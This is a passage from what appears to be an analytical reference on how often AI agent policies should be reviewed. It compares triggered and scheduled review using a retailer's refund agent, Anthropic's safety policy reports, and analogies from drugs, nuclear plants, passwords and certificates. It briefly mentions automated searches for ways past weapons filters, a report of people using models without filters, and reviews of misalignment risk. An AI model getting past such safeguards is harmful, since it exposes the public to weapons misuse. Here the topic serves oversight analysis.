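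None of the published reasons for the changes is an incident. The filters came back in April, and no later changelog entry mentions them. Anthropic reported cybersecurity incidents involving its models on 30 July and 9 September, but the policy has not changed since 8 July. The policy may have been adequate, because a good rule can be badly implemented. But outsiders cannot know whether anyone checked, because a changelog records only changes. A one-line entry such as "reviewed after the September incident; no change" would show that someone had. The retailer should keep the same kind of record so that its next finance director can see whether a review took place.

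### What outsiders can check

The events that trigger a review usually happen inside the organisation, where outsiders can't see them. If the refund agent's supplier promises to review its safeguards after any material change, a customer can't tell whether such a change has occurred. A fixed deadline, such as a report due by 14 February, lets the customer check whether the supplier kept its promise.

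Anthropic also publishes dated goals for its safety work. One was for an automated system to find ways past the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026. The achievement is harder to check than the dates, because Anthropic itself compared the system with the bounty results.

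Regular reports also give outside experts something to examine. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research, then wrote a second version to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

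These reviews have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their review appeared 67 days after the report, more than a third of the way through the longest permitted interval.

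Anthropic also promises to commission an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could therefore confirm that the February report came out on time with the right sections and signatures without revealing that the report had missed 50,000 people using models without filters.

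### New York City's annual audits

The best evidence on how scheduled review requirements work in practice comes from hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

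For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". A fixed date therefore helps outsiders only if they also know which employers have to meet it.

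Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb below which discrimination becomes a concern. Auditors calculate the ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, so if a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply to it, and either way nobody would see the audit. The 18 reports are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

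In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department's enforcement of the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right place.

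Complaints are a kind of trigger, but applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. The law looked well observed because there were only two complaints in two years. The department's own check did little better, although it didn't depend on complaints, so the two sets of auditors probably got different results because one looked harder. The 17 cases are only "potential" non-compliance, so the true number may be lower. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat a year with few complaints as evidence of compliance.

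Because the New York law uses a date alone, an audit stays valid for a year even if the supplier updates the tool the next day. An employer could therefore meet every deadline and still publish results for software it no longer uses.

The retailer can guard against these failures with little effort. It can put the date of the next review in the policy and have someone other than the policy's owner, such as the internal auditor, ask for the result. To prevent routine approval, the reviewer can record what they tried to prove wrong, such as the $130 refund or the warehouse comparison. An entry containing only "reviewed, no issues" should count as a missed review.

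### Whether the rules need a fixed cycle too

The rules for developers also go out of date. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code favoured updating it every two years, with only rare exceptions. There is a good case for this. A company needs months to build the processes that a rule requires, and may never finish if the text keeps changing. Regulators can compare one year's reports with the next year's only if both cover the same questions. And if the text were always open to amendment, companies with large legal teams would be well placed to keep arguing for exceptions.

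The opposing argument is that two years is a very long time in AI. The Code came out in July 2025, so a two-year cycle puts its first regular update in mid-2027. By December 2026, Anthropic had published five new versions of its own policy since the Code came out, and OpenAI had released a model it rated Critical for hacking ability. A regulator that learns something important in the first month of a cycle would have to wait 23 months to write it into the Code, unless it could use an exception.

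The Code partly avoids this problem because it leaves many details to the developers' own frameworks. Measure 1.3 requires those frameworks to be at least state-of-the-art, a standard that can rise without any change to the Code's text. But the leading developers largely determine the state of the art, so if they all loosen their frameworks, as Anthropic did in one respect with version 3.0, the standard might fall too.

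A two-year cycle seems reasonable for the general duties, provided that the companies review their own frameworks more often and the conditions for exceptions are defined. Calling early updates "rare" does not help anyone decide whether a particular event justifies one. Thresholds and technical definitions probably need a shorter cycle. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update definitions in the state's own law, such as "frontier model". The legislature still has to adopt any change, which could take another year.

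## Evidence from fields that have tried both kinds of review

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares scheduled with event-triggered review of AI policies, so the evidence comes by analogy from older fields that have weighed both. American regulators dropped a scheduled review of new drugs, declined to add one for nuclear plants, and told websites to stop making people change passwords on a schedule. Website certificates, by contrast, are moving toward more frequent scheduled replacement, with fixed lifetimes that will soon be a small fraction of what they were.

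### What AI researchers have argued so far

Most proposals for overseeing AI companies combine the two kinds of review. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want independent evaluators to work inside the companies continuously, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. As a stopgap, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-up after events. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture, and separate reviews triggered by training runs, releases and incidents. It also acknowledges there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification, and setting that threshold is the hardest part of writing an event-based rule.

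*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff who know the review date may change their habits only around that date. If a model release triggers the review instead, the good behaviour at least coincides with a risky moment. On the other side, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a developer shouldn't wait until it notices a jump in a model's abilities, because by then the jump may be too big for the safeguards. It scored one developer 10% for evaluation frequency, partly for this reason.

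All of this is plausible, but none of it comes with measurements. *R-BED* (2026), a framework that uses both calendar reviews and triggers to assess AI systems, lists seven hypotheses about its own method and states that nobody has tested any of them.

### Drug safety

Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep looking for them once a drug is on sale. A safety signal is information about a possible side effect that deserves investigation. It can come from a doctor, a patient or a medical journal at any time. A periodic report summarizes what is known about a drug on a date fixed in advance.

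In 2007 the US Congress added a scheduled review to the FDA's routine monitoring. The agency had to analyse the side-effect reports for each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues (2016) found in *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses* that 300 of 458 newly approved products had a scheduled analysis, which led to a new safety warning or similar label change for 11 of them. Scheduled analyses accounted for less than 2% of the 713 safety-related label changes in the study.

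An FDA pilot on five drugs took more than 1,000 staff hours and produced 22 issues to follow up, according to Pink Sheet's *NME postmarketing safety reviews are labour-intensive, US FDA finds*. Only about one analysis in 27 ended in a new label, so if the later analyses took as long as the pilot's, the FDA spent about 5,500 hours for each drug whose label changed. The later analyses may have been faster once staff had practice. The pilot raised more than four issues per drug, which shows that a review can look productive even when few reviews lead to a label change.

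Congress abolished the requirement in December 2016. The analyses were long summaries of reports that FDA staff were already reading, and FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* calls them "largely redundant." It also notes that many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, so their review never came due. The replacement still follows a schedule. According to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*, staff screen reports on certain new drugs every week for three years.

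European figures look quite different. Companies that sell medicines in the EU send regulators periodic reports comparing each drug's benefits with its risks. Of 70 such reports on biological medicines from mid-2008 to mid-2010, 26 (37%) led to a change in the official product information. In an earlier sample of biological medicines, periodic reports contributed to 38% of regulators' safety actions.

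The most likely reason for the gap is that the American analysis reexamined old evidence, while a European report adds material from the company, including trial results and reports from around the world. The way label changes are counted may also explain part of it. Where two systems run side by side, a change is credited to whichever one handled it, and neither percentage shows how many changes would never have happened without the schedule. The American figure comes closer because it measures what the review added to existing monitoring. However, FDA (2024) describes the study as the agency's own, and the agency had an interest in dropping the work.

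Following up signals also takes a lot of work. Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) examined 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025 and validated 33, which went to the EU's drug safety committee, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). National regulators supplied another 27. EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) records that 26 of these 60 signals led to new product information and 21 were still open. It also lists 906 completed assessments of periodic reports, but not how many led to changes, so the results of the two kinds of review can't be compared for 2025.

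Older data have the same problem. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* found that 101 of 172 signals (59%) led to updates between 2012 and 2016. That is higher than 37%, but staff had discarded the weak signals before the committee saw them, whereas every periodic report is assessed.

Among the biological medicines, reports also led to changes more often for newer products, at 46% for those up to ten years old against 15% for older ones. The EU has since stopped requiring routine reports for generics and well-established drugs. But new safety concerns still arise with old drugs. *A description of signals during the first 18 months* covers 125 signals that reached the EU committee in 2012 and 2013, when the median drug involved had been on sale for about 12 years. A single review 18 months after launch would have come years before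 most of these signals.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's molecule stays the same. Reviewers are discovering side effects it always had, and each year of use leaves fewer to find. A refund agent on its third model is more like a new drug, so two reviews that find nothing justify a longer interval only if the agent has also stayed the same. The FDA could also rely on signals because so many people take each drug. European regulators received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, enough to show patterns even though doctors report only a small share of reactions. A retailer with one agent may get a single complaint, which is too few to show a pattern.

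### Earthquakes, floods and nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that operators review the safety of a whole nuclear plant about every ten years. Its 2013 guide explains that over a decade, standards and scientific knowledge change, equipment ages, experienced staff leave, and small modifications add up. These reasons would apply to an AI agent too. The United States has no such review. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on inspectors stationed at the plants, evaluations of each change, and new orders when it learns of a problem.

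In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose defences assumed about 6 metres. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had made a trial calculation in 2008 that gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres, and had asked for more study instead of raising the defences. The calculation was an obvious trigger for review, and Japan also had safety reviews every ten years, but neither got the defences raised in time.

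An NRC task force then proposed a rule requiring American plants to recheck their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. NRC's *Overview of Proposed Approach to Actively Assess External Hazards* (2016) lists the three options that staff considered: write the rule, change nothing, or improve the agency's existing processes so that it actively looks for new information. Staff preferred the third, and the Commission agreed in February 2016. NRC later gave the same grounds for turning down a petition for a rule.

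SECY-16-0144, the staff paper that set out the details, recommends a "routine, proactive, and systematic" programme in which NRC staff meet outside specialists periodically, collect new hazard information, judge how much it changes the risk and record their decisions. The Commission acted on the paper in May 2017.

Speed is the best argument for this approach. If a new flood study appears at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next scheduled recheck is five years away on average. Someone who reads such studies as they come out could act within months. But a rule would have required each plant to do the work by a set date, while the programme depends on the NRC's own staff and budget.

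Critics think the NRC gave up too much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* criticizes the NRC for requiring plant owners to re-evaluate their hazards after Fukushima but not to update their protection to match. This complaint is about failing to act on a review's findings, and it would also apply to a scheduled review that produced only a report. TEPCO's 2008 calculation is the obvious example of a finding that was not acted on.

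Nobody can settle the dispute by counting accidents, because floods severe enough to damage a reactor are too rare. Opinion differs even within the US government. Since 1993, the Department of Energy has required its own facilities to review natural-hazard assessments every ten years, though the original reasons for choosing ten years are not on record.

The case is therefore evidence about what experts preferred. It also suggests that a continuing process needs assigned staff, since the NRC has people whose job is to read hazard research. If the retailer says it will "keep an eye on" its refund agent but gives nobody the time to do so, it has chosen to leave things alone, which is the option the NRC's staff rejected.

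### Passwords

Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every 60 or 90 days, so that a stolen password would stop working at the next change even if nobody had noticed the theft. In theory, this is a good use of a fixed schedule, because password thefts are hard to notice.

In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested whether scheduled password changes worked. They used old accounts from the University of North Carolina, where users had had to change their passwords every three months. From scrambled copies of each user's successive passwords, the researchers recovered many of the originals. They could then measure, for more than 7,700 accounts, how much one password helps in guessing a later one. It helped a lot, because people often made small edits, such as raising a final digit by one. For 17% of accounts, someone who knew an old password could guess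 the next one in fewer than five attempts at the login page. An attacker who also had a stolen scrambled copy of the new password could test guesses at full speed and find 41% of new passwords within three seconds.

These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the method needed an earlier password that the researchers could crack, so people with strong passwords were less likely to be in the sample. For most accounts, the forced change would still have kept out an attacker who had only a few guesses. All the accounts came from one university, and the study didn't count actual break-ins.

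Password expiry gives little protection against guessing, even when people choose strong passwords. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attack is certain to succeed. If the user picks a new random password every quarter, the attacker can try a quarter of the possibilities before each change, and the chance of success over the year is still 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%.

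The US federal *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) state that services "SHALL NOT" require periodic password changes but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The previous edition only advised against periodic changes. In a comment on the website of NIST, which publishes the guidance, Singh gives the usual explanation, that people who have to invent a password every few months settle for simpler ones.

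The new rule's obvious weakness is that a service can't force a password change after a theft it doesn't know about. NIST accepted that weakness because scheduled changes were a poor remedy and partly made things worse by encouraging bad passwords.

The comparison with password changes is loose, because a policy review is supposed to find something out, while a new password only has to be different. But just as users can raise the last digit of a password by one, reviewers can change the date on last year's review and sign it. The retailer can check for this by comparing two years' reviews. If the reviewer tried the same test on the same refunds and wrote the same sentence, the second review probably added little.

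### Website certificates

A website's certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. A company called a certificate authority issues it after confirming that the applicant controls the web address. The information can go out of date, for instance if the owner sells the address or a thief copies the certificate's secret key.

The event-based remedy is to revoke the certificate, which the authority must do within 24 hours in some cases. Revocation protects a visitor only if somebody notices the problem, the authority revokes the certificate, and the visitor's browser checks its status and gets an answer in time. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, explains that authorities often fail to revoke certificates even when everyone knows which ones to revoke. Expiry is far more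 dependable because the browser only has to compare the date in the certificate with its own clock.

The Forum therefore voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime from 398 days. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the new limits as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027, and 47 days from 15 March 2029. Hicks confirms in *47 day certificates* that the 200-day limit is already in force.

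The ballot also cuts how long an authority may reuse an old check of who controls the address, from 398 days to 10. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a check that was already 398 days old, so browsers might rely on a check made 796 days earlier. From 2029, the maximum will be 57 days.

Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the change, none voted against, and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favour, but they don't do the work of renewing sites' certificates. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, considered the final cut in maximum certificate lifetime, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's worry that sites without automatic renewal might give up encrypted connections altogether. A site would need about eight renewals a year instead of one, and visitors see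 an alarming warning page if a renewal is missed.

The Forum argues from how the system works, and the ballot includes no count of the attacks that shorter lifetimes would prevent. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on software doing the renewals. A program can check control of a web address as thoroughly the eighth time in a year as the first, but it can't decide whether $100 is still a sensible refund limit. The retailer can therefore copy the 47-day approach for its automatic checks, but it has no reason to call in the finance director that often.

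Browsers also reject expired certificates automatically, while most review dates have no such enforcement. BP's action on startup supervisors at Texas City was due in 2001 and still open six years later, and missing the deadline did not stop anything from operating.

### What separates the cases

Three conditions explain most of the differences: whether anyone can detect the event and respond to it, how much a scheduled review costs, and whether repeating the review makes it worse.

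| Field | Detecting the event | Cost of a scheduled review | Effect of repetition | Present approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US | Good for common problems, because of the volume of reports | Over 200 staff hours per drug in the pilot | Staff reread known reports | Weekly screening and signals |
| Medicines, EU | Similar | High for companies and regulators | Fewer changes as products age | Periodic reports and signals |
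| Nuclear hazards, US | Good if specialists follow the research | High | Unknown | Continuing programme, no ten-yearly rule |
| Passwords | Poor | Small, but every user pays it | New passwords resemble old ones | Change after evidence of compromise |
| Certificates | Mixed, and the response often fails | Close to zero with automation | None for a program | Short fixed lifetimes |

A stolen certificate key can go unnoticed just as a stolen password can, yet scheduled password changes have been dropped while scheduled certificate renewals are becoming more frequent. Difficulty of detection alone therefore doesn't explain the choice. The two cases differ because people get tired of inventing new passwords, while software can renew certificates indefinitely.

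A review that rarely finds anything can also be worth doing if it costs little. The retailer's annual review takes about one working day. If that day costs $400 and one review in 27 leads to a change, as with the FDA's analyses, the retailer spends about $10,800 per change. A rise in the refund agent's error rate from 2% to 2.7% costs $1,400 a week, so catching one such rise eight weeks earlier would save $11,200, more than the cost of all 27 reviews. The FDA's result is therefore a much stronger reason to drop a 200-hour review that rereads familiar data than to drop a one-day review.

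These conditions can conflict. Reducing the work in a review often means giving the reviewer a form to fill in, which makes it easier to copy last year's answers. Anthropic had the opposite problem with its three-monthly evaluations, which were so demanding that meeting the deadline took time away from developing better tests.

### Where the agent's triggers fall

The same three conditions give different answers for different changes to the refund agent.

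| Change | Can the retailer detect it? | Cost of checking by date | Effect of repetition | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | Often, if the logs record it | Low for a search of the logs | Small if the search varies | Certificate revocation |
| Scope change | Yes, because its own staff make the change | Low: compare the agent with its approved policy | Small | None of the four |
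| Upstream update | Only if the supplier announces it or a test reveals it | A few dollars a year for automatic probes | None for a program | Certificate renewal |
| Staff turnover | Departures, yes; fading skills, no | A few hours | Clerks may learn the test | Ten-yearly nuclear review |
| Gradual change in customers or errors | Rarely | A day or more | The reviewer may copy last year's work | European periodic drug reports |

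Incident-triggered review can fail when several people have to act in turn, which is the main reason certificate revocation fails. OpenAI's staff likewise saw three signs of trouble between May and July 2026 before anyone ordered a full investigation. A retailer that relies on incident triggers needs to test the whole chain, for example by planting a fake $300 refund in the logs and seeing whether the finance director hears of it. *R-BED* calls such a test a scheduled challenge and suggests running one every month to every year, depending on the risk. It keeps these tests separate from calendar reviews, which only check whether the evidence and approvals are still current.

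The case for an event trigger is strongest for scope changes, since the retailer can review the change before it takes effect. None of the four fields has a close parallel. Drug regulators can't review a side effect before it occurs, and thefts happen without advance notice. Scheduled reviews can still find changes that somebody made without asking, unless the daily comparison with the approved settings has already found them.

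Suppliers announce some upstream updates but not others. A supplier's notice is an event that can trigger a review, and a retailer with a pinned model version has time to respond. An unannounced change resembles a certificate that is no longer trustworthy but that the browser still accepts. The remedy is similar: a simple automatic check at short, fixed intervals. The cases differ after the check, because a browser can simply reject an expired certificate, while a retailer whose probe result has changed still has to rerun tests.

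The ten-yearly nuclear review is the closest case for staff turnover, but ten years is far too long for a department that loses 30% of its staff each year. When the retailer tests its clerks for fading skills, it should draw a new set of past refund decisions each time, because clerks who judge the same 20 every year will remember the answers.

When change is gradual, no single event prompts the retailer to review its policy, but the two drug systems suggest how to use a fixed date instead. A reviewer who only rereads the clerk's checks is repeating the American analysis, except that the year's total may show something new. The warehouse comparison is closer to a European periodic report because it adds evidence that nobody looks at during the rest of the year.

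## Combining triggers with a fixed review date

The refund agent needs a fixed review date as well as triggers because some changes never set off a trigger. How often to hold the scheduled review depends largely on how many changes the triggers miss.

### A model of stale time

A simple model can put numbers on this. The model is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it against real review records.

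Suppose that changes which invalidate the policy arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Triggers catch a share p of them (the trigger coverage), and the retailer deals with those after an average delay d. The rest wait for the next scheduled full re-review, which happens every T years. A change that arrives at a random moment between two reviews waits half the interval on average, so:

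mean stale time = pd + (1 − p)T/2

If triggers catch 75% of invalidating changes, the retailer deals with those in two weeks, and a full re-review takes place every six months, the mean stale time is 33 days. With the six-monthly review alone, it would be 91 days. If re-reviews after a trigger took six weeks, the mean would rise to 54 days, so slow responses lose much of the benefit.

With triggers alone, a missed change can go undetected indefinitely. At six invalidating changes a year, triggers with 75% coverage miss three every two years, and all three are still causing harm at the end of that period unless someone happens to find them.

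### Choosing the interval

Let c be the cost of one scheduled review and h the harm that an invalidating change does per year of stale time. The yearly cost of reviews and stale policies is then:

c/T + λh[pd + (1 − p)T/2]

The delay d after a trigger doesn't depend on T, so it has no effect on the best interval. The other two costs pull in opposite directions: longer intervals mean fewer reviews but more harm from missed changes. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

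T = √(2c / (λh(1 − p)))

For the refund agent, take c = $8,000, λ = 6 and h = $40,000. This review is much more thorough than the one-day, $400 review described earlier. At the same daily rate, $8,000 pays for 20 working days, enough to label 590 fresh test cases, compare refunds with the warehouse's records, try every payment route and have the clerks practise handling refunds by hand. The retailer would lose roughly $40,000 a year if the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 2.4%.

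| Trigger coverage | Best interval | Yearly cost of scheduled reviews and missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 months | $62,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 months | $43,800 |
| 0.75 | 6.2 months | $31,000 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 months | $19,600 |

The last column leaves out the cost of running the triggers and responding to them. At 75% coverage, harm during the two-week delay adds about $6,900 a year.

Getting the interval somewhat wrong costs little. At 75% coverage, reviewing annually would cost about $38,000 a year and reviewing every three months $39,500, compared with $31,000 at the best interval. The 12-month limit in several AI rules would therefore be too long for this agent, but waiting that long would add only about $7,000 a year.

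### What inspection theory adds

Engineers have long had the same problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed. A hospital's standby generator, for example, may be broken for months before a power cut reveals it. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the best-known solution in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes its two costs as a fixed charge for each inspection and a loss for every unit of time a failure goes undetected.

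If a failure is equally likely at any moment, the best interval between inspections is approximately the square root of twice the inspection cost divided by the product of the failure rate and the cost of downtime. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, notes that the classic formula for how often a shop should reorder stock has the same form. The refund agent's formula replaces the failure rate with the rate of missed changes, λ(1 − p). At 75% coverage, the textbook's more exact equation, which follows a system only until its first failure, gives 5.5 months instead of 6.2.

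That kind of precision isn't worth much effort. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact 1963 method with three simpler ones on a worked example, found that the expected costs differed by less than half a percent, and recommended using whichever method was handy.

*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* comes closer to combining triggers with review dates. In its model, a failed system always shows symptoms eventually, but an inspection can find the failure sooner. The symptoms act as triggers. The retailer can't assume that symptoms will appear, because a wrongly approved refund may never look different from a correct one.

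The 1963 model also assumes that every inspection finds the failure if there is one, which is too generous for a policy review. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature survey in which software inspections found on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents. If the retailer's review did no better, a missed change would wait about seven and a half months on average with six-monthly reviews, because the first review would often not find it. Mean stale time would rise from 33 days to 68.

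Even that assumes each review has an independent 57% chance of finding the problem. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen separate faults that a scheduled test can reveal from faults that it can't. The second kind may stay hidden for the system's whole life unless an overhaul or a real emergency exposes it. A reviewer who only reread the clerk's checks would never find a story that fools both the agent and the clerk, no matter how often they reviewed them.

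Rausand and Lundteigen also describe a way to reduce the cost of testing safety valves. Fully closing a valve often means shutting down the plant, so operators close it partway more often, which reveals some faults, and do the full test less often. Suppose the retailer's one-day, $400 review would find 40% of missed changes. By the same formula, the retailer should hold the short review about every two months and the full one about every eight, which would cut the yearly cost from $31,000 to about $28,400. The 40% is a guess and the saving is small, so a single review date every six months is a reasonable choice for one agent. A company with 50 agents might find the extra schedule worthwhile.

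### Estimating trigger coverage

The retailer can estimate its trigger coverage only by looking for changes that the triggers missed, which is another reason to keep a scheduled review. Suppose that over two years the triggers catch nine invalidating changes and scheduled reviews find three more, for an estimated coverage of 9/12, or 0.75. True coverage is at most 0.75, because any change that both the triggers and the reviews missed would increase the total. If the reviews found only 57% of what the triggers missed, the triggers missed about five changes, and coverage was about 0.63.

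Twelve changes is also a small sample, so even if the reviews found everything, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population, including animals they never see, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later catching a second group. If most of the second group already have marks, the population is probably small. El-Emam and Laitenberger apply this method to two people who inspect the same software independently. In their simulations of six versions of the method, a formula by Chapman worked best for deciding whether to inspect again.

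To use it, the retailer's reviewer compares the agent with the frozen copy of the policy and lists every invalidating change *before* reading the trigger log. Suppose the list contains six of the nine changes that the triggers caught, plus the three that they missed. The triggers therefore caught six of the reviewer's nine changes, which suggests a coverage of 0.67 and a total of 13.5 changes. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a coverage of 0.68 and a total of 13.3.

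The simplest form of the method assumes that every change is equally easy to find. But changes that are hard for a trigger to catch are often hard for a reviewer to find too. The trigger and reviewer lists then overlap too much, so the method overestimates coverage.

American hospitals provide a real figure for comparison. The inspector general of the US health department identified harm among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had recorded it. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 harm events, and that the answer was unclear for another 16%. Coverage was therefore between 35% and 51%. The inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals had missed 86%, according to TechTarget, so coverage appears to have improved a great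 deal.

The hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many cases staff didn't consider what had happened to be harm, or said recording it wasn't standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and fewer still led to improvements. A retailer should therefore count a change as caught only if a re-review dealt with it. By that standard, the hospitals would have caught well under half of the harm events.

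### False alarms

A retailer could raise its coverage by making its triggers more sensitive, but most changes to an agent and its surroundings are harmless. Suppose there are 500 changes a year, counting every edit to the agent's instructions, every revision of a web page it reads, every entry in a supplier's changelog and every staff move. Only six of them invalidate the policy. A screen that detects 75% of the important changes and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give these results in an average year:

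| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidates the policy | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Harmless | 24.7 | 469.3 | 494 |
| Total | 29.2 | 470.8 | 500 |

Only about 15% of the alarms (4.5 of 29.2) are correct. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are so many harmless changes that even a 5% error rate produces more than five false alarms for every real one.

A more sensitive screen might detect 90% of the important changes but wrongly flag 20% of the others. It would raise about 104 alarms a year, 75 more than before, and only 5% would identify important changes. The higher coverage would save the retailer about $10,000 a year after it adjusted the review interval, so the extra alarms are worth having only if each costs less than about $133 to investigate. A quarter-day targeted review costs about $100, which is just under that limit, but a full day's work costs $400, which is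 far above it. The calculation also leaves out the fatigue that 104 alarms would cause.

Search engines face a similar problem on a much larger scale, because they keep copies of web pages and must decide when to fetch each page again. Some websites send a signal when a page changes, but the signals are unreliable. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) checked one set of pages whose signals earlier researchers had treated as perfect. Fewer than 20% of the signals came with a real change, and more than half of the changes produced no signal.

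Under certain assumptions, the best rule for a search engine is to treat each signal about a page as extra time since the last visit. The search engine visits the page again once the real time plus the extra time reaches a set limit. A reliable signal adds a lot of time and a poor one adds little. A page with no signals still gets a visit when the real time alone reaches the limit, so the rule combines triggers with a fixed date.

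For the refund agent, each alarm that is right 15% of the time would count as about six weeks of elapsed time. With a limit of six months and 29 alarms a year, the retailer would hold a full $8,000 review roughly every six weeks. This is far too often because the rule assumes the only way to check a signal is to fetch the whole page, which here means holding a full review. The retailer should first have someone spend ten minutes on each alarm to dismiss most of the false ones, and save full reviews for the alarms that remain.

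### Why event-based control looks so good

A famous result in control engineering favours event-based control over periodic control. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two as ways to keep a randomly wandering value near zero. Periodic control resets the value at fixed times, while event-based control resets it only when it has strayed a set distance, d, in either direction.

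Suppose a random walk's variance grows by one unit per unit of time. If a controller resets the walk to zero every h units of time, the average squared error is h/2. If it instead resets the walk whenever it reaches a distance d from zero, the average time between resets is d², and the average squared error is d²/6. When d² equals h, both methods make the same number of resets on average, so the comparison is fair. The event-based error is then h/6, a third of the periodic error.

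Event-triggered resets do better because a fixed timetable sometimes resets the value when it is already close to zero and at other times leaves it alone when it is far away. Event-triggered resets had a 4.7-to-one advantage over a more conventional periodic controller, which applies a steady correction instead of an instant reset.

The controller result doesn't carry over to policy review, where it would mean that triggers cut stale time to a third without any extra reviews. It depends on the controller measuring the exact value at every moment and correcting it instantly. In the stale-time model, that would mean catching every change with no delay, and a retailer that could do so would need no scheduled reviews. No instrument measures how far a policy's reasoning has drifted from the truth, so triggers rely on substitutes such as version numbers and complaints. The people who then meet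 to correct the policy may also make the wrong decision.

Even in a mathematical model, the advantage of event triggers is sensitive to missing reports. In *Scheduling packets for event-triggered control*, Rabi and Johansson (2009) modeled a sensor that loses some of its messages to the controller. Once a quarter of them were lost, event-based control did no better than periodic control with no losses, though it still did better when both lost the same share. The refund agent's triggers also miss a quarter of changes, but the match is a coincidence. The retailer is worse off in one respect, because a change its triggers miss may never produce a second signal, whereas in the model the sensor sends another message later if the value keeps wandering. Rabi and Johansson suggest studying a hybrid that adds occasional periodic samples.

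The number of agents can also determine which method works better. In *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023) studied groups of controllers designed to keep their values equal. Above a certain group size, a fixed schedule worked better than triggers even when no messages were lost. These "agents" are equations, so the study is only weak evidence about companies with many AI agents. Still, such a company shouldn't assume that a rule that works for one agent will work for 50.

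### Changes that arrive together

The stale-time model assumes that changes arrive independently, but real changes often cluster. Before the holidays, the retailer might raise the refund limit, hire temporary clerks and add a new delivery company within the same two weeks.

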